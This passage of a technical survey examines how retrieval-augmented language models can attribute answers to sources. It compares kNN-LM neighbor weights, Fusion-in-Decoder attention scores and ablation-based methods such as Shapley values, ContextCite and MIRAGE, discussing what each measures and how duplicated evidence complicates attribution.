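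**A neighbor can help predict a token without supporting the sentence.** Another passage in Khandelwal and colleagues' appendix concerns a singer named Gauthier, who made her operatic debut in Pavia in 1909 as Micaela in Bizet's "Carmen". The nearest neighbor, with 36% of the weight, describes new operas that Mahler brought to a theatre, one of them "Carmen". It's good evidence that Bizet wrote an opera of that name, but it provides no evidence about Gauthier. It would be useless as a citation for the completed sentence, even though it influenced the prediction of "Carmen" more than any other stored sentence did.

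BehnamGhader and colleagues tested kNN-LM with λ at 0.65 and a small set of statements for each item. One item was the sentence "The robot will weigh less on mars than earth but will have the same", with "mass" and "mars" as candidate completions, and the model ranked "mars" higher. They attribute the error to the search, which missed the statement that a planet's gravity doesn't change an object's mass and instead retrieved a statement that an object's weight decreases as the force of gravity decreases.

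That statement contains neither "mass" nor "mars", so a neighbor from it can't have added to the probability of either word. It did take up weight that might otherwise have gone to other neighbors. If no neighbor had supplied either word, each would have kept 35% of the probability the base model gave it, and the base model's preference between them would have stood. BehnamGhader and colleagues list only some of the retrieved statements, so another one may have supplied "mars". Either way, the statement about gravity affected the probabilities but wasn't the source of "mars".

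kNN-LM can also retrieve support for an answer and have no way to use it. For "The mass of earth causes the pull of gravity on", the system ranked "newton" above "earth". It had retrieved statements that a planet's mass causes the pull of gravity on that planet and that Earth is a planet. Together these show that the answer is "earth". But in the stored text the word after "the pull of gravity on" is "that", so the neighbor at this position adds weight to "that" and none to "earth".

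**The datastore may be built from the base model's own training text**, as in the main WikiText-103 experiments. The two parts of the sum then aren't fully separate, because the base model's 0.60 for "Berlin" may come partly from training on the sentence that produced the nearest neighbor. If so, the neighbor's term understates the sentence's total influence, and deleting the stored pair doesn't remove what the weights learned from the sentence.

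Another experiment by Khandelwal and colleagues comes closer to separating the effect of retrieving text from the effect of training on it. They trained a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and gave it a datastore of about 3 billion tokens. Perplexity fell from 19.59 to 13.73, lower than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion tokens. The base model had not been trained on most of the stored text, so most neighbors could have influenced the prediction only through their terms in the probability.

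### What the neighbors do for the prediction

Surprisingly, kNN-LM helps even when the datastore holds only text that the base model has already trained on. Better memory of that text does not seem to explain most of the gain. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a second model until it had memorized the whole training set. Blending its predictions with the base model's improved perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 when they used the retrieved neighbors instead.

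Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, looked for other causes. Their base model had a perplexity of 21.75 on WikiText-103, and adding neighbors reduced it to about 19.1. They then replaced the datastore of roughly 150 million vectors with a trained table containing one vector for each of the 33,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The table served as a second output layer. Its input was the vector that kNN-LM uses for its search, which comes from one step earlier in the last layer than the vector the base model uses for prediction. Blending the table's predictions with the base model's gave a perplexity of 20.35. Xu and colleagues report that this recovers about 55% of the gain from kNN-LM without retrieval.

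This result does not change the exact shares, since the neighbors in a real kNN-LM still supply the same terms. But it weakens the natural assumption that, if two stored sentences raised the probability of "Berlin", the system did better because it found them. On average, a system with no stored sentences achieves more than half of the improvement, apparently because a second prediction from a slightly different internal vector corrects some of the errors of the first.

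This result is an average over a benchmark and doesn't hold for every prediction. In the rugby example, it is hard to believe that anything mattered except the one sentence about the captain. Xu and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the rest of the gain with the trained table. Giving each token more vectors in the table brought no consistent benefit, whereas perplexity kept improving as they added more of the real datastore. The stored examples therefore contribute something the table doesn't, but a list of neighbors doesn't show for which tokens.

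Xu and colleagues were also surprised to find that approximate search worked better than exact search. Approximate search sometimes misses true nearest neighbors and gets distances slightly wrong, but perplexity rose from 19.17 to 19.74 when they computed everything exactly. Part of this increase came from the temperature, a constant that divides the distances before the softmax. Once they had tuned it, accurate distances helped with the full datastore, but approximately chosen neighbors still worked better than exact ones. They suspect that exact search fits the training text too closely.

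This complicates the explanation. The system doesn't use the most similar contexts in the collection, and this slightly improves its predictions. A list of the neighbors it used is still accurate, but they aren't necessarily the best matches available, and some could probably be swapped for others with little effect on the prediction. The shares also depend on the temperature. In the Berlin example, raising it from 1 to 3 cuts the nearest neighbor's weight from 67% to 45%, although the three neighbors and their distances stay the same.

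Later designs give up some transparency for better predictions or less storage. In *Adaptation Approaches for Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Bhardwaj, Polovets and Sunkara (2022) argue that squared distance isn't the best way to weight neighbors in a new subject area, and they adjust it with a score from a small trained network. The terms still add up exactly, but their sizes now depend partly on a second network. *MLP Memory* (2025) replaces the datastore with a network trained to output the kind of distribution that the neighbors would have given, because a WikiText-103 datastore takes up nearly 500 GB even for the smallest version of GPT-2. Such a system might make nearly the same predictions as kNN-LM, but it would have no neighbors for a reader to inspect.

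### What kNN-LM is good and bad at

Khandelwal and colleagues found that neighbors helped most with rare patterns, such as names, facts and near-duplicates of stored sentences. Lower perplexity did not reliably predict improvements in other abilities.

*kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) tested the method on writing. A small GPT-2 model read the first 100 tokens of 5,000 WikiText-103 passages and continued each for 150 tokens, with and without neighbors. Three professional English teachers and editors compared 45 pairs of continuations each and preferred the text written without neighbors 51% of the time, effectively a tie. One reason is that the neighbors improved the prediction for only 42% of the tokens in the test set. On average, large gains on some tokens outweighed small losses on most of the others. The neighbors' distribution also spread out faster than the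 base model's as the generated text grew longer, probably because the model was now searching with its own imperfect sentences. So if neighbors explain anything, they are likely to explain the beginning of a long answer better than its end.

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tried kNN-LM with three larger models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. kNN-LM did slightly better than the base models on most tests that involved recognizing a text's topic or sentiment, and usually worse on questions that require reasoning. One question asked for an actor who had both starred in *Stargate SG-1* and appeared as a guest in *Twin Peaks*. Wikipedia has the two facts in separate paragraphs. The neighbors supplied only names of *Stargate* actors, which fit half of the question, and the search could not combine them with the other half.

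Better search wouldn't have been enough. Geng and colleagues also ran a version in which the correct answer was always among the neighbors. Accuracy on NaturalQuestions rose from 23.6% to 46.4%, but the system still got more than half of the questions wrong because other neighbors or the base model outweighed the correct answer. BehnamGhader and colleagues had seen a related problem on a smaller scale. Even with 100 neighbors, kNN-LM tended to take many of them from the same statement and miss other statements it needed.

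No published experiment seems to have tested whether kNN-LM's neighbors work as explanations. Bhardwaj and colleagues measure how often the correct next token appears among the neighbors, and how often the neighbors give it a higher probability than the language model does, but both are measures of prediction. Geng and colleagues come closer by reading neighbors and their contexts to find out why answers went wrong, but they don't check what a reader would learn from them. Khandelwal and colleagues only give examples in which the neighbors did much better than the base model, so the examples can't show how informative a typical list of neighbors is.

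It would be fairly easy to test whether the neighbors help people predict the system's output. Experimenters could show people the neighbors behind a prediction, edit or delete one of the source documents, and ask what the system will now write. If they guessed no better than people who hadn't seen the neighbors, the list would be accurate but of little use to them. If the datastore held only text that the base model had never trained on, the experimenters could make each edit by recomputing a few stored pairs, without retraining the model.

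## Fusion-in-Decoder: attention as a sign of which passage was used

Fusion-in-Decoder's output can't be split into an exact sum of contributions, as kNN-LM's can. But retrieved text can affect the answer only through the decoder's cross-attention, which gives every token of every passage a numerical weight. Combining these weights for each passage produces a ranking of the passages that looks a lot like a list of sources and takes almost no extra computation.

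### How the decoder reads the passages

Izacard and Grave give the encoder the question, the title of a Wikipedia article and a passage from it, with a marker before each. *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* writes the whole model in one line:

$$a = D([E(\tilde{p}_1); \ldots; E(\tilde{p}_N)])$$

Here p̃ᵢ is passage i with the question and title attached, E is the encoder, the square brackets denote joining the encodings end to end, and D is the decoder, which produces the answer a. Each input can have up to 250 tokens, so with 100 passages the decoder can attend to up to 25,000 encoded tokens.

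The smaller version of the model has 12 decoder layers with 12 cross-attention heads in each. A head is one copy of the attention mechanism with its own trained weights. It turns the decoder's current vector into a query q, and each encoded token j into a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, which are also vectors. It then computes

$$\alpha_j = q \cdot k_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\alpha_j}}{\sum_m e^{\alpha_m}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j w_j v_j$$

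The raw score αⱼ measures how well token j matches the query. The softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 across all tokens in all passages, and the head uses them to take a weighted average of the value vectors.

Encoding each passage separately makes the attention weights easier to interpret. Any information a head gets from the vectors for the Bonn passage comes from that passage, its title, the question or the encoder's parameters. In a prompted model, a head that attends to the third passage may be getting information that came from the first.

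This separation lasts only until the first decoder layer. The output of that layer mixes all the passages, and the queries in the next layer depend on the mixture.

### A score for each passage

Scoring passages by attention began as a way to train better retrievers. Training a retriever normally requires questions paired with relevant passages, which people have to label by hand. A common shortcut is to count any passage that contains the answer as relevant. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, show how this can go wrong. If the question is where Ada Lovelace was born, a sentence saying that she died in London would count as relevant because it contains the answer, "London". They proposed training the retriever on the attention of the reader, their name for the model that produces the answer.

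Their score for passage p and question q is the average raw score of the passage's tokens, over all layers and all heads, at the moment when the decoder produces the first token of the answer:

$$G_{q,p} = \operatorname*{mean}_{j \in p,\; k,\; h} \; \alpha_{0,j,k,h}$$

The 0 stands for the first output token, j for a token in the passage's input, k for a layer and h for a head. Izacard and Grave chose this score by comparing how well the resulting retrievers worked. After one round of training with it, the system answered 46.8% of NaturalQuestions validation questions correctly. It got 46.0% when they took the highest-scoring token in each passage instead of the average, and 45.8% when they averaged over the whole answer.

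The average uses raw scores, before the softmax, so it doesn't measure the passage's share of the attention. For example, one head might give the four tokens in one passage raw scores of 6, 0, 0 and 0, and the four tokens in another 2, 2, 2 and 2. The second passage ranks higher, with an average of 2 against 1.5, but the softmax gives the first passage 93% of the weight, nearly all of it on a single token. A passage that contains the answer in one word and is otherwise off topic could therefore rank low.

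*Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) changed the formula to average wⱼ‖vⱼ‖, where ‖vⱼ‖ is the length of a token's value vector, because a token's contribution to the output depends on that length as well as on its weight wⱼ. A token with a weight of 0.30 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds only 0.03, while one with a weight of 0.05 and a length of 2 adds 0.10. The paper reports slightly better results with this version. The formula still ignores the vectors' direction, so two large contributions that cancel each other out would both count as important.

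Another complication is that every passage has its own copy of the question. Tamber, Pradeep and Lin (2023), in *Scaling Down, LiTting Up*, used the value-weighted score to re-rank search results. It worked better when they set the scores of all tokens before the passage text to zero. Apparently, some of what earlier versions of the score counted as attention to the passages was attention to the question.

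### The ten-passage test

Izacard and Grave tested their attention score by cutting the number of retrieved passages from 100 to 10. With all 100, their model's exact match on NaturalQuestions was 48.2, meaning that 48.2% of its answers were identical to an accepted answer apart from details such as capital letters and punctuation. Exact match fell to 42.9 when they kept the retriever's top ten passages, but only to 46.8 when they kept the ten with the highest attention scores.

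Retrievers trained on these scores also improved. With keyword search as the starting point, two rounds of training raised the share of validation questions with the answer in the top 20 passages from 59.3% to 80.4%. The scores therefore carry information about which passages are useful for answering a question.

Later work found the same thing at the level of individual tokens. In *Optimizing Retrieval-augmented Reader Models via Token Elimination*, Berchansky, Izsak and colleagues (2023) studied 1,000 questions that call for long answers. For each question, they included a passage known to be relevant among the 100 passages and looked at the 10% of tokens with the most attention. In the decoder layer they examined most closely, the relevant passage consistently supplied more of these tokens than any other passage. They then removed tokens that had received little attention while the model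 was partway through generating its answer. This cut the running time by up to 62.2% on one dataset and lowered answer quality by no more than 2%.

### From "highly attended" to "relied on"

None of this work set out to explain individual answers. Using the scores for that purpose, so that the passage with the highest score counts as the one the answer came from, depends on four premises:

1. Retrieved text affects the answer only through cross-attention.
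2. What the decoder takes from a passage's tokens comes from that passage.
3. The score measures how much the decoder took.
4. If that passage had been different, the answer would have been different or less probable.

The architecture guarantees that information from the passages reaches the decoder only through cross-attention. Separate encoding nearly guarantees that each passage's tokens carry only that passage's content, apart from the attached question. The attention score is a rough measure of how much information the decoder took from a passage, as the two formulas and the problem with the question tokens suggest, but it could be improved. The last premise is the weakest, because the decoder can take information from a passage without the answer depending on it.

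The ten-passage test doesn't establish that premise, only that the ten passages with the most attention usually contain enough for the model to answer about as many questions correctly. But retrieval for these questions is highly redundant. In a later experiment on a subset of NaturalQuestions, an average of 16.7 of the 100 passages mentioned the answer, so a good selection of ten will often include several that do. The model might have used any of them, or a different one each time. The test also compares only the total number of correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the model's answer to each question stayed the same. Likewise, deleting tokens with little attention shows only that the remaining tokens are sufficient on average.

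A passage's score also depends on which other passages are present, as Izacard and Grave note. This makes redundancy a problem for attention, much as it is for kNN-LM's neighbors. Suppose the Berlin passage gets 90% of the weight in some head and the other passages share the remaining 10%. If we add an exact copy of the Berlin passage, the encoder produces identical vectors for both, so with the same query each copy gets about 47%. Deleting either copy brings the other back up to 90% and hardly changes the head's output, so the answer doesn't depend on having both copies, even though each had nearly half the attention.

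Attention can also be high on a passage when the answer comes from somewhere else. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2021) report an example in *Attention-guided Generative Models for Extractive Question Answering*. The question was how many Cracker Barrel restaurants there are in the United States. The retrieved passage, from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, gives 645, and the model's attention was highest on that number, but the model answered 639. Its training data included the same question with the answer 639, from a 2017 copy, and Xu and colleagues present the case as one of memorized, outdated information. A citation based on attention would have pointed to a passage that contradicts the answer.

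Xu and colleagues wanted to extract answers directly from the passages. They trained Fusion-in-Decoder models and used the models' attention to select a span of text for each question. The span ran from the most attended position for the first answer token to the most attended position for the last. They scored both this span and the model's generated answer against the accepted answers.

| Model | Exact match of the generated answer | Exact match of the attended span |
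|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 48.03 | 41.63 |
| Larger model | 52.58 | 35.15 |
| Larger model, also trained to attend to the answer | 53.43 | 50.03 |

These results are for the NaturalQuestions test set. The larger model generates a correct answer more often, but its attention singles out a correct answer less often. Xu and colleagues suggest that a deeper model may depend less on lining up its output with particular input words. The last row is perhaps more worrying for anyone who wants to use attention as an explanation, because extra training changed the attention a great deal but barely changed the accuracy of the answers.

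This is limited evidence about passages, because an attended span fails the test if it is one word too long, even when it is in the right passage. Xu and colleagues also used only the last decoder layer, whereas Berchansky and colleagues found that attention in the second and third layers concentrated most on the relevant passage. Attention may well identify the right passage more often than the right words.

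### The 2019 dispute

Before Fusion-in-Decoder existed, researchers had argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) mostly studied small models that classify texts, for example film reviews as positive or negative. According to Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed poorly with two other measures of a word's importance, including the effect of leaving the word out. Jain and Wallace could also replace a trained model's attention weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction.

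Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to the replacement experiment because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights freely for each text, while a real model's weights come from a trained component that works together with the rest of the network. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to produce unusual attention, the weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. They also tested how useful the weights were by giving them to a simpler model that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 (F1) with the original weights and 0.700 with the unusual ones. On some datasets, attention hardly mattered. A news classifier scored 0.964 with trained attention and 0.960 with equal weights for every word, so it was a poor test of either side's argument.

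Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation without it being the only one. That is a reasonable reply to the replacement experiment, but it doesn't help much with citations, where the reader wants to know about one particular passage. They accepted the finding that attention agrees poorly with the effect of leaving words out, which is the part of the dispute that bears most directly on influence. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) concludes only that researchers must be extremely careful about what they infer from attention patterns.

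### Editing the passages with the most attention

An experimenter can test whether attention is a sign of influence by changing the passages that receive the most attention and checking whether the answer changes. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) did this with Fusion-in-Decoder.

Chen and colleagues used entity substitution, which replaces the answer in a passage with another of the same type, such as a person, place, organization, date or number. One of their questions was when the Buffalo Bills last won their division. In a passage that credits the 1995 Bills with the win, they changed "1995" to "1936" and left the rest unchanged. If the model then answers "1936", it is following the edited text. They made the edits after retrieval, so that the edits couldn't affect which passages were retrieved, and used only questions that the model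 had already answered correctly.

In the partial version of the experiment, they edited only some of the passages that mentioned the answer, chosen at random, by retrieval score, or by Izacard and Grave's attention score. Editing a random quarter of these passages, about four per question on NaturalQuestions, changed the answer 8% of the time, compared with about 30% for the quarter with the highest attention scores.

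This is causal evidence, and it favors attention over chance by a wide margin. But choosing passages by retrieval score worked about as well as choosing them by attention. The retriever ranks passages before the reader has processed any of them, so its ranking can't contain information about what the reader did. If that ranking predicts the effect of an edit as well as attention does, the attention scores may mostly reflect how relevant a passage is to the question. However, Chen and colleagues used the version of the system whose retriever had learned to imitate the reader's attention, so the two rankings probably overlapped a good deal. The comparison might look different with an independent retriever.

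About 70% of the answers also stayed the same after the edits to the passages with the most attention, so those passages, as a group of about four, weren't necessary for those answers. The original answer was still in unedited passages and, in some cases, in the model's weights.

Chen and colleagues also tried the reverse, editing every passage that mentioned the answer except for the few with the most attention:

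| Passages left unedited | NaturalQuestions: original answer | NaturalQuestions: substitute | TriviaQA: original answer | TriviaQA: substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 41% | 33% | 41% | 37% |
| Top 3 | 69% | 12% | 66% | 20% |
| Top 5 | 79% | 6% | 77% | 13% |

When only one passage was unedited and about fifteen were edited, the model still gave the original answer more often than the substitute. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model relies on a few relevant passages and largely ignores the others, even those that contain an answer.

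Some of the original answer's advantage comes from the model's weights, though. When a random half of the passages had the original answer and the other half had the substitute, the model gave the original 52% of the time on NaturalQuestions and the substitute 25% of the time. On TriviaQA the gap was wider, at 59% to 15%. Since the passages were evenly split, the gap was probably due to the model's parametric memory. That memory would also help the original answer when only one passage still supports it, so the figures in the table overstate that passage's own effect.

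Attention in Fusion-in-Decoder is therefore useful for shortlisting passages that probably influenced the answer, but it is much less reliable for choosing which one to cite as the source.

### Citations from attention in prompted models

*Unveiling the Magic* (2024) applies the same ideas to prompted models. It takes the attention from the answer's tokens to each document, weights it by the size of the value vectors as in *Atlas*, and uses the result to train a retriever.

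*Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous conference submission that cites work from 2026, goes further and turns attention into citations. The model answers without being told to cite, and the software records the attention of a single head. The software splits the answer into clauses, averages the head's attention over each clause's tokens, and adds up the attention that falls on each source sentence. For each clause, it cites the sentence with the most attention and any other sentence with more than half as much. If the attention is too spread out, it gives the clause no citation.

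Choosing the head takes most of the work. The researchers had each model answer 200 questions about long documents, then used a separate network that measures similarity of meaning to match clauses in the answers to source sentences. They picked the head whose attention most often fell on the matching sentence, penalizing heads that also concentrated on one sentence when a clause had no match. One head was enough, and averaging the ten best heads of one model lowered its score from 82.7 to 81.2.

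On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions and summaries based on long documents, this method reached a citation F1 of 82.7 to 86.4 with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The much larger GPT-4o scored 65.6 when prompted to write its own citations, and matching sentences by similarity after the answer was complete scored at most 68.2. LongCite-8B, which was trained to write citations, scored 72.0 with its written citations and 86.4 with citations taken from its attention.

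The paper's subtitle refers to faithful source attribution, but the F1 score measures support. GPT-4o read each statement with its cited sentences and judged whether they supported it fully, partly or not at all, and whether each citation was relevant. The researchers didn't delete or edit any cited sentences to see whether the answer would change. Their method of choosing the head also favors support over influence, because the head had to agree with a measure of similarity between answer and source. A head that only located text resembling what the model was about to write would do very well.

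The paper cites some causal evidence from Wu and colleagues, who found that disabling a small set of "retrieval heads" made models much worse at recalling facts from long inputs. This shows that recall depends on those heads, but not that the sentence with the most attention at a given moment determined the answer. The new selection method also picks out a substantially different pattern of heads from theirs.

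Unlike Fusion-in-Decoder, prompted models also don't encode each passage separately. One of the paper's examples asks which city had a processional way decorated with a panel of a striding lion. An early passage says that the Ishtar Gate led into Babylon, and a later one says that the panel stood north of the Ishtar Gate. The method cites both, as a reader would want. But the model's vectors for "Ishtar Gate" in the later passage could already have contained "Babylon" from the earlier one. Attention to the later passage could then have supplied the whole answer, and the attention weights wouldn't show that part of it came from the earlier passage.

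In another example, the question asks what year the arena that hosted a hockey game was completed. LongCite-8B correctly named the arena, gave the year as 1998, and cited a sentence that describes the building. The attention method instead cited a sentence that places the game in that arena, and the paper presents this as a correction that reveals the evidence the model really used. The new citation supports the game's location but doesn't mention 1998, so the year must have come from another sentence or from the model's weights.

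## Removing passages to measure their influence

The most direct way to test whether a passage influenced an answer is to remove the passage from the prompt and run the model again, which researchers call ablation. With kNN-LM, a short calculation gives the effect of deleting a neighbor, but a prompted model has to run again for every removal.

### Keeping the answer fixed

Suppose a prompted model receives several passages about Germany and answers "Berlin". An experimenter can delete the Berlin passage, have the model answer again, and compare the two answers. Or she can append the original answer to the shortened prompt and compute the probability that the model now gives it. For a longer answer, this is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the shortened prompt and the earlier tokens of the original answer. The product shrinks quickly as answers get longer, so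 researchers usually report how much its logarithm falls when the passage is deleted.

Keeping the answer fixed gives a finer measurement than generating a new one. In an example from *ProvenAI*, a removal lowers the probability of a word from 0.9 to 0.6. A model that always picks the most probable token would write that word both times, so comparing the two texts would show no effect. Comparing new answers can also exaggerate an effect. If the model first writes "Berlin is the capital" and then "Germany's capital is Berlin", only the wording has changed. However, only a new answer shows what the model would write without the passage. A fall in the original answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.30 might mean that the model now prefers "Bonn" or declines to answer.

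Keeping the answer fixed when passages are removed can also hide indirect effects. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a response that states that a man was born in 1990 and then adds that he is 34. Removing the source of the birth year should make the first statement less probable, but it may hardly affect the second, because the fixed text just before it still contains "1990". The age then seems to come from no source.

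### Two passages with the same fact

Leave-one-out is the simplest ablation measure. It subtracts the answer's probability with one passage removed from its probability with all the passages. Its weakness is overdetermination, as the two-passage example below shows. In the middle column, passages A and B each state that Berlin is the capital. In the last column, each contains half of what the model needs, so neither helps without the other.

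| | Either passage is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with A and B | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Probability with only A, or only B | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Probability with neither | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each passage | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Shapley value of each passage | 0.19 | 0.19 |

When either passage is enough to support the answer, removing one lowers the answer's probability only from 0.98 to 0.97, so leave-one-out gives each passage a score of 0.01. These scores understate the passages' combined influence, because removing both lowers the probability by 0.38.

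Shapley values, which come from game theory, were designed for dividing a joint result among the participants. The calculation adds the passages to an empty prompt one at a time, records how much each one raises the probability when it arrives, and averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ f(\text{passages before } i, \text{ and } i) - f(\text{passages before } i) \right]$$

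Here f is the probability of the fixed answer given a set of passages, and n is the number of passages. Adding A first raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.97, a gain of 0.37. Adding it second raises the probability by 0.01. The average gain is 0.19 for A and the same for B.

The two Shapley values add up to 0.38, the difference between the probability of "Berlin" with both passages (0.98) and with neither (0.60). Shapley values always add up to the difference between the results with everything included and with nothing included, as *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) notes when it uses them to divide credit among retrievers. The remaining 0.60, which is 61% of the final probability in this example, comes from the model's weights and the wording of the question rather than from either passage.

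Shapley values divide credit among passages but don't measure how much the model took from each one. If A and B duplicate each other, the model might have used only A, and each would still get 0.19. The last column of the table shows that passages that are useless without each other also get 0.19 each, so an editor who wants to delete one can't tell from the scores which case applies. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases, but when the model needs both passages, their scores add up to 0.76, twice their combined effect. *Document Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a set of workshop slides, recommends examining how highly scored documents interact as well as scoring each one.

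Exact Shapley values also require the probability for every possible subset of passages, which means 1,024 runs for ten passages and more than a million for twenty. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, identify this amount of computation as the main obstacle to using them on retrieved documents. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes Shapley values for each output token and finds that exact values are feasible only for a few documents. It also acknowledges that part of its method assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic because documents retrieved for one question tend to overlap. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, in *TokenShapley*, combine Shapley values with a datastore search inspired by kNN-LM to trace single words, such as a year or a name.

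### ContextCite

ContextCite makes the calculation affordable by assuming that the effects of removing different sentences simply add up. It works as follows:

1. Split the retrieved text into sentences.
2. Make 32 shortened versions of the text, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. Run the model on each version with the original answer fixed, and convert the answer's probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit.
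4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present. The fitting method, LASSO, sets the weights of most sentences to zero.
5. Use each sentence's weight as its score.

Thirty-two runs are enough even for a context of 98 sentences, as in one of the examples, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of runs required grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

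Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge a set of scores by how well it predicts the effects of further removals. They first measure how far the answer's log-probability falls when they remove the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. They also take random subsets of the text and check how closely the order of their summed scores matches the order of the answer's actual probabilities. On question answering and news summaries, with two small open models, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, similarity of meaning and average attention. Attention came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini, so anyone relying on it would need to know in advance whether it works for their model.

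Both measures define influence as the effect of removal, so they can't test whether that definition is right. A separate test on planted instructions comes closer to an independent check. The researchers hid commands in the retrieved text, such as one to begin the answer with a strange phrase, and kept the cases in which the model followed them. They therefore already knew the cause of the answer, and ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time. However, some of these test sets had only about twenty examples, and a planted command is much easier to identify than one of several passages that all mention Berlin.

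Duplicate passages are a problem because their effects aren't additive. In the two-passage example, an ordinary linear fit to the log-odds gives A and B equal weights and predicts a probability of 0.74 for "Berlin" with neither passage, when the true value is 0.60. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected this kind of failure. They suggest holding back a few runs from the fit to check whether the linear model predicts them, and distrusting the scores if it doesn't.

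### How often duplicates matter

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often long documents repeat the facts needed to answer a question. Financial reports, for example, often give a figure in a chart and again in the text. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions had an exact copy of a required fact outside the location listed as evidence. Among questions on financial reports, the share was 54%. An AI model labelled the copies, and two people who reviewed part of its work mostly agreed with it. Where they disagreed, the model had usually missed copies.

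The researchers then gave four models six pages at a time and hid the evidence. When they hid only the listed location and a copy remained elsewhere, 76–94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they hid every copy, 20–53% did. For 41–56% of the correct answers, depending on the model, hiding only the listed location made it seem unnecessary, although the answer did depend on the fact stated there. Each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 answers, so the exact values are uncertain, but the effect was large for all four models.

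Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on these pages with one text-only model. The listed evidence scored about a third as high as when the fact appeared only once, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The copies' combined score was about the same as that of a single unduplicated source, as would happen if a fixed amount of credit were divided among them. A system that cited every source above a fixed score could therefore lose a citation because more sources agreed with the answer.

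Acting on single removals can lead a system to withhold correct answers, which is a more serious problem than splitting credit. EVICT hides the region a model cites and withholds the answer if it stays the same, on the assumption that the model wasn't using the document. Yuan and colleagues calculate that if one of their models cited the listed evidence, this rule would withhold 86% of its correct answers to questions with duplicated evidence, compared with 16% when the fact appeared only once.

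To deal with duplicates, Yuan and colleagues built a tool that writes down the fact in question, searches the document for other places that state it, and hides those as well. With three of the models, the share of answers that survived fell to 32–38%, from 76–86% when they hid only the listed evidence. Hiding every copy shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model read. Yuan and colleagues point out that no combination of removals can show that. If A and B state the same thing, hiding A, B or both would give the same results whichever one the model had read.

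### Tracing an answer with gradients

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) present MIRAGE in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The method removes all the passages together, then examines the model's internals to find which ones influenced the answer.

MIRAGE first compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the passages at each position in the answer. Function words such as "the" usually depend little on the passages, while a date or a name may depend on them heavily. MIRAGE keeps the tokens whose probabilities shift the most. Because this step removes all the passages at once, a duplicate can't make up for a removed passage at this stage. In the two-passage example, the probability of "Berlin" would drop clearly, from 0.98 with the passages to 0.60 without them.

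For each token it keeps, MIRAGE finds the token the model would have preferred without the passages. It then restores the passages and uses gradients, the rates at which an output changes as an input changes, to calculate how strongly a tiny change to each passage token would affect the gap in probability between the two candidates. It selects the passage tokens with the largest gradients, for example the top 5%, and cites the documents they come from.

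Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE's citations with human judgments of whether each document supported the answer, on short questions in five languages. The citations matched the human judgments 83.4% of the time without tuning and 86.7% after tuning on 142 labelled examples. A much larger model trained to judge support reached 84.2% using machine translation. For questions that call for long answers, Qi and colleagues scored the citations with a model trained to judge support. MIRAGE's citations had an F1 of 45.6 with Zephyr and 27.6 with LLaMA 2, compared with 30.6 and 26.0 for the citations those models wrote themselves.

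These scores all measure support, although the method was built to find influence. In one of the paper's examples, a document seems to have influenced a sentence without supporting it. The question was how a library's bar code sets off its alarm. One retrieved document explained that someone who accidentally triggers a security system can stop the siren by entering a code on the keypad. The model wrote that entering the code *prevents* false alarms, and cited the document. MIRAGE gave the sentence no citation, and Qi and colleagues count this in its favor because the document doesn't support the claim. But an answer about library books would be unlikely to mention a keypad unless a retrieved document had mentioned one. The model most likely used the document but misrepresented it. If so, the document influenced the sentence and MIRAGE missed it. Deleting the document and recomputing the sentence's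 probability would help test this.

Gradients also describe the effect of tiny changes, and removing a passage is a large change. If the model is almost certain of "Berlin", a small change to one passage may barely affect the output, even if deleting the passage would affect it more. Qi and colleagues warn that the choice of gradient method can affect how faithful the result is, and that MIRAGE may cite several documents for the same repeated information.

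### Predicting the effect of removal from attention

Attention weights are available as soon as the model has produced its answer, and the work on Fusion-in-Decoder suggested that they carry some information about influence. But a model has hundreds of attention heads, and knowing which to trust is difficult. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) used ablation to determine this. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient. To score a source, AT2 takes the attention each head gives it while the model writes the answer, multiplies that by the head's coefficient, and adds the results over all heads.

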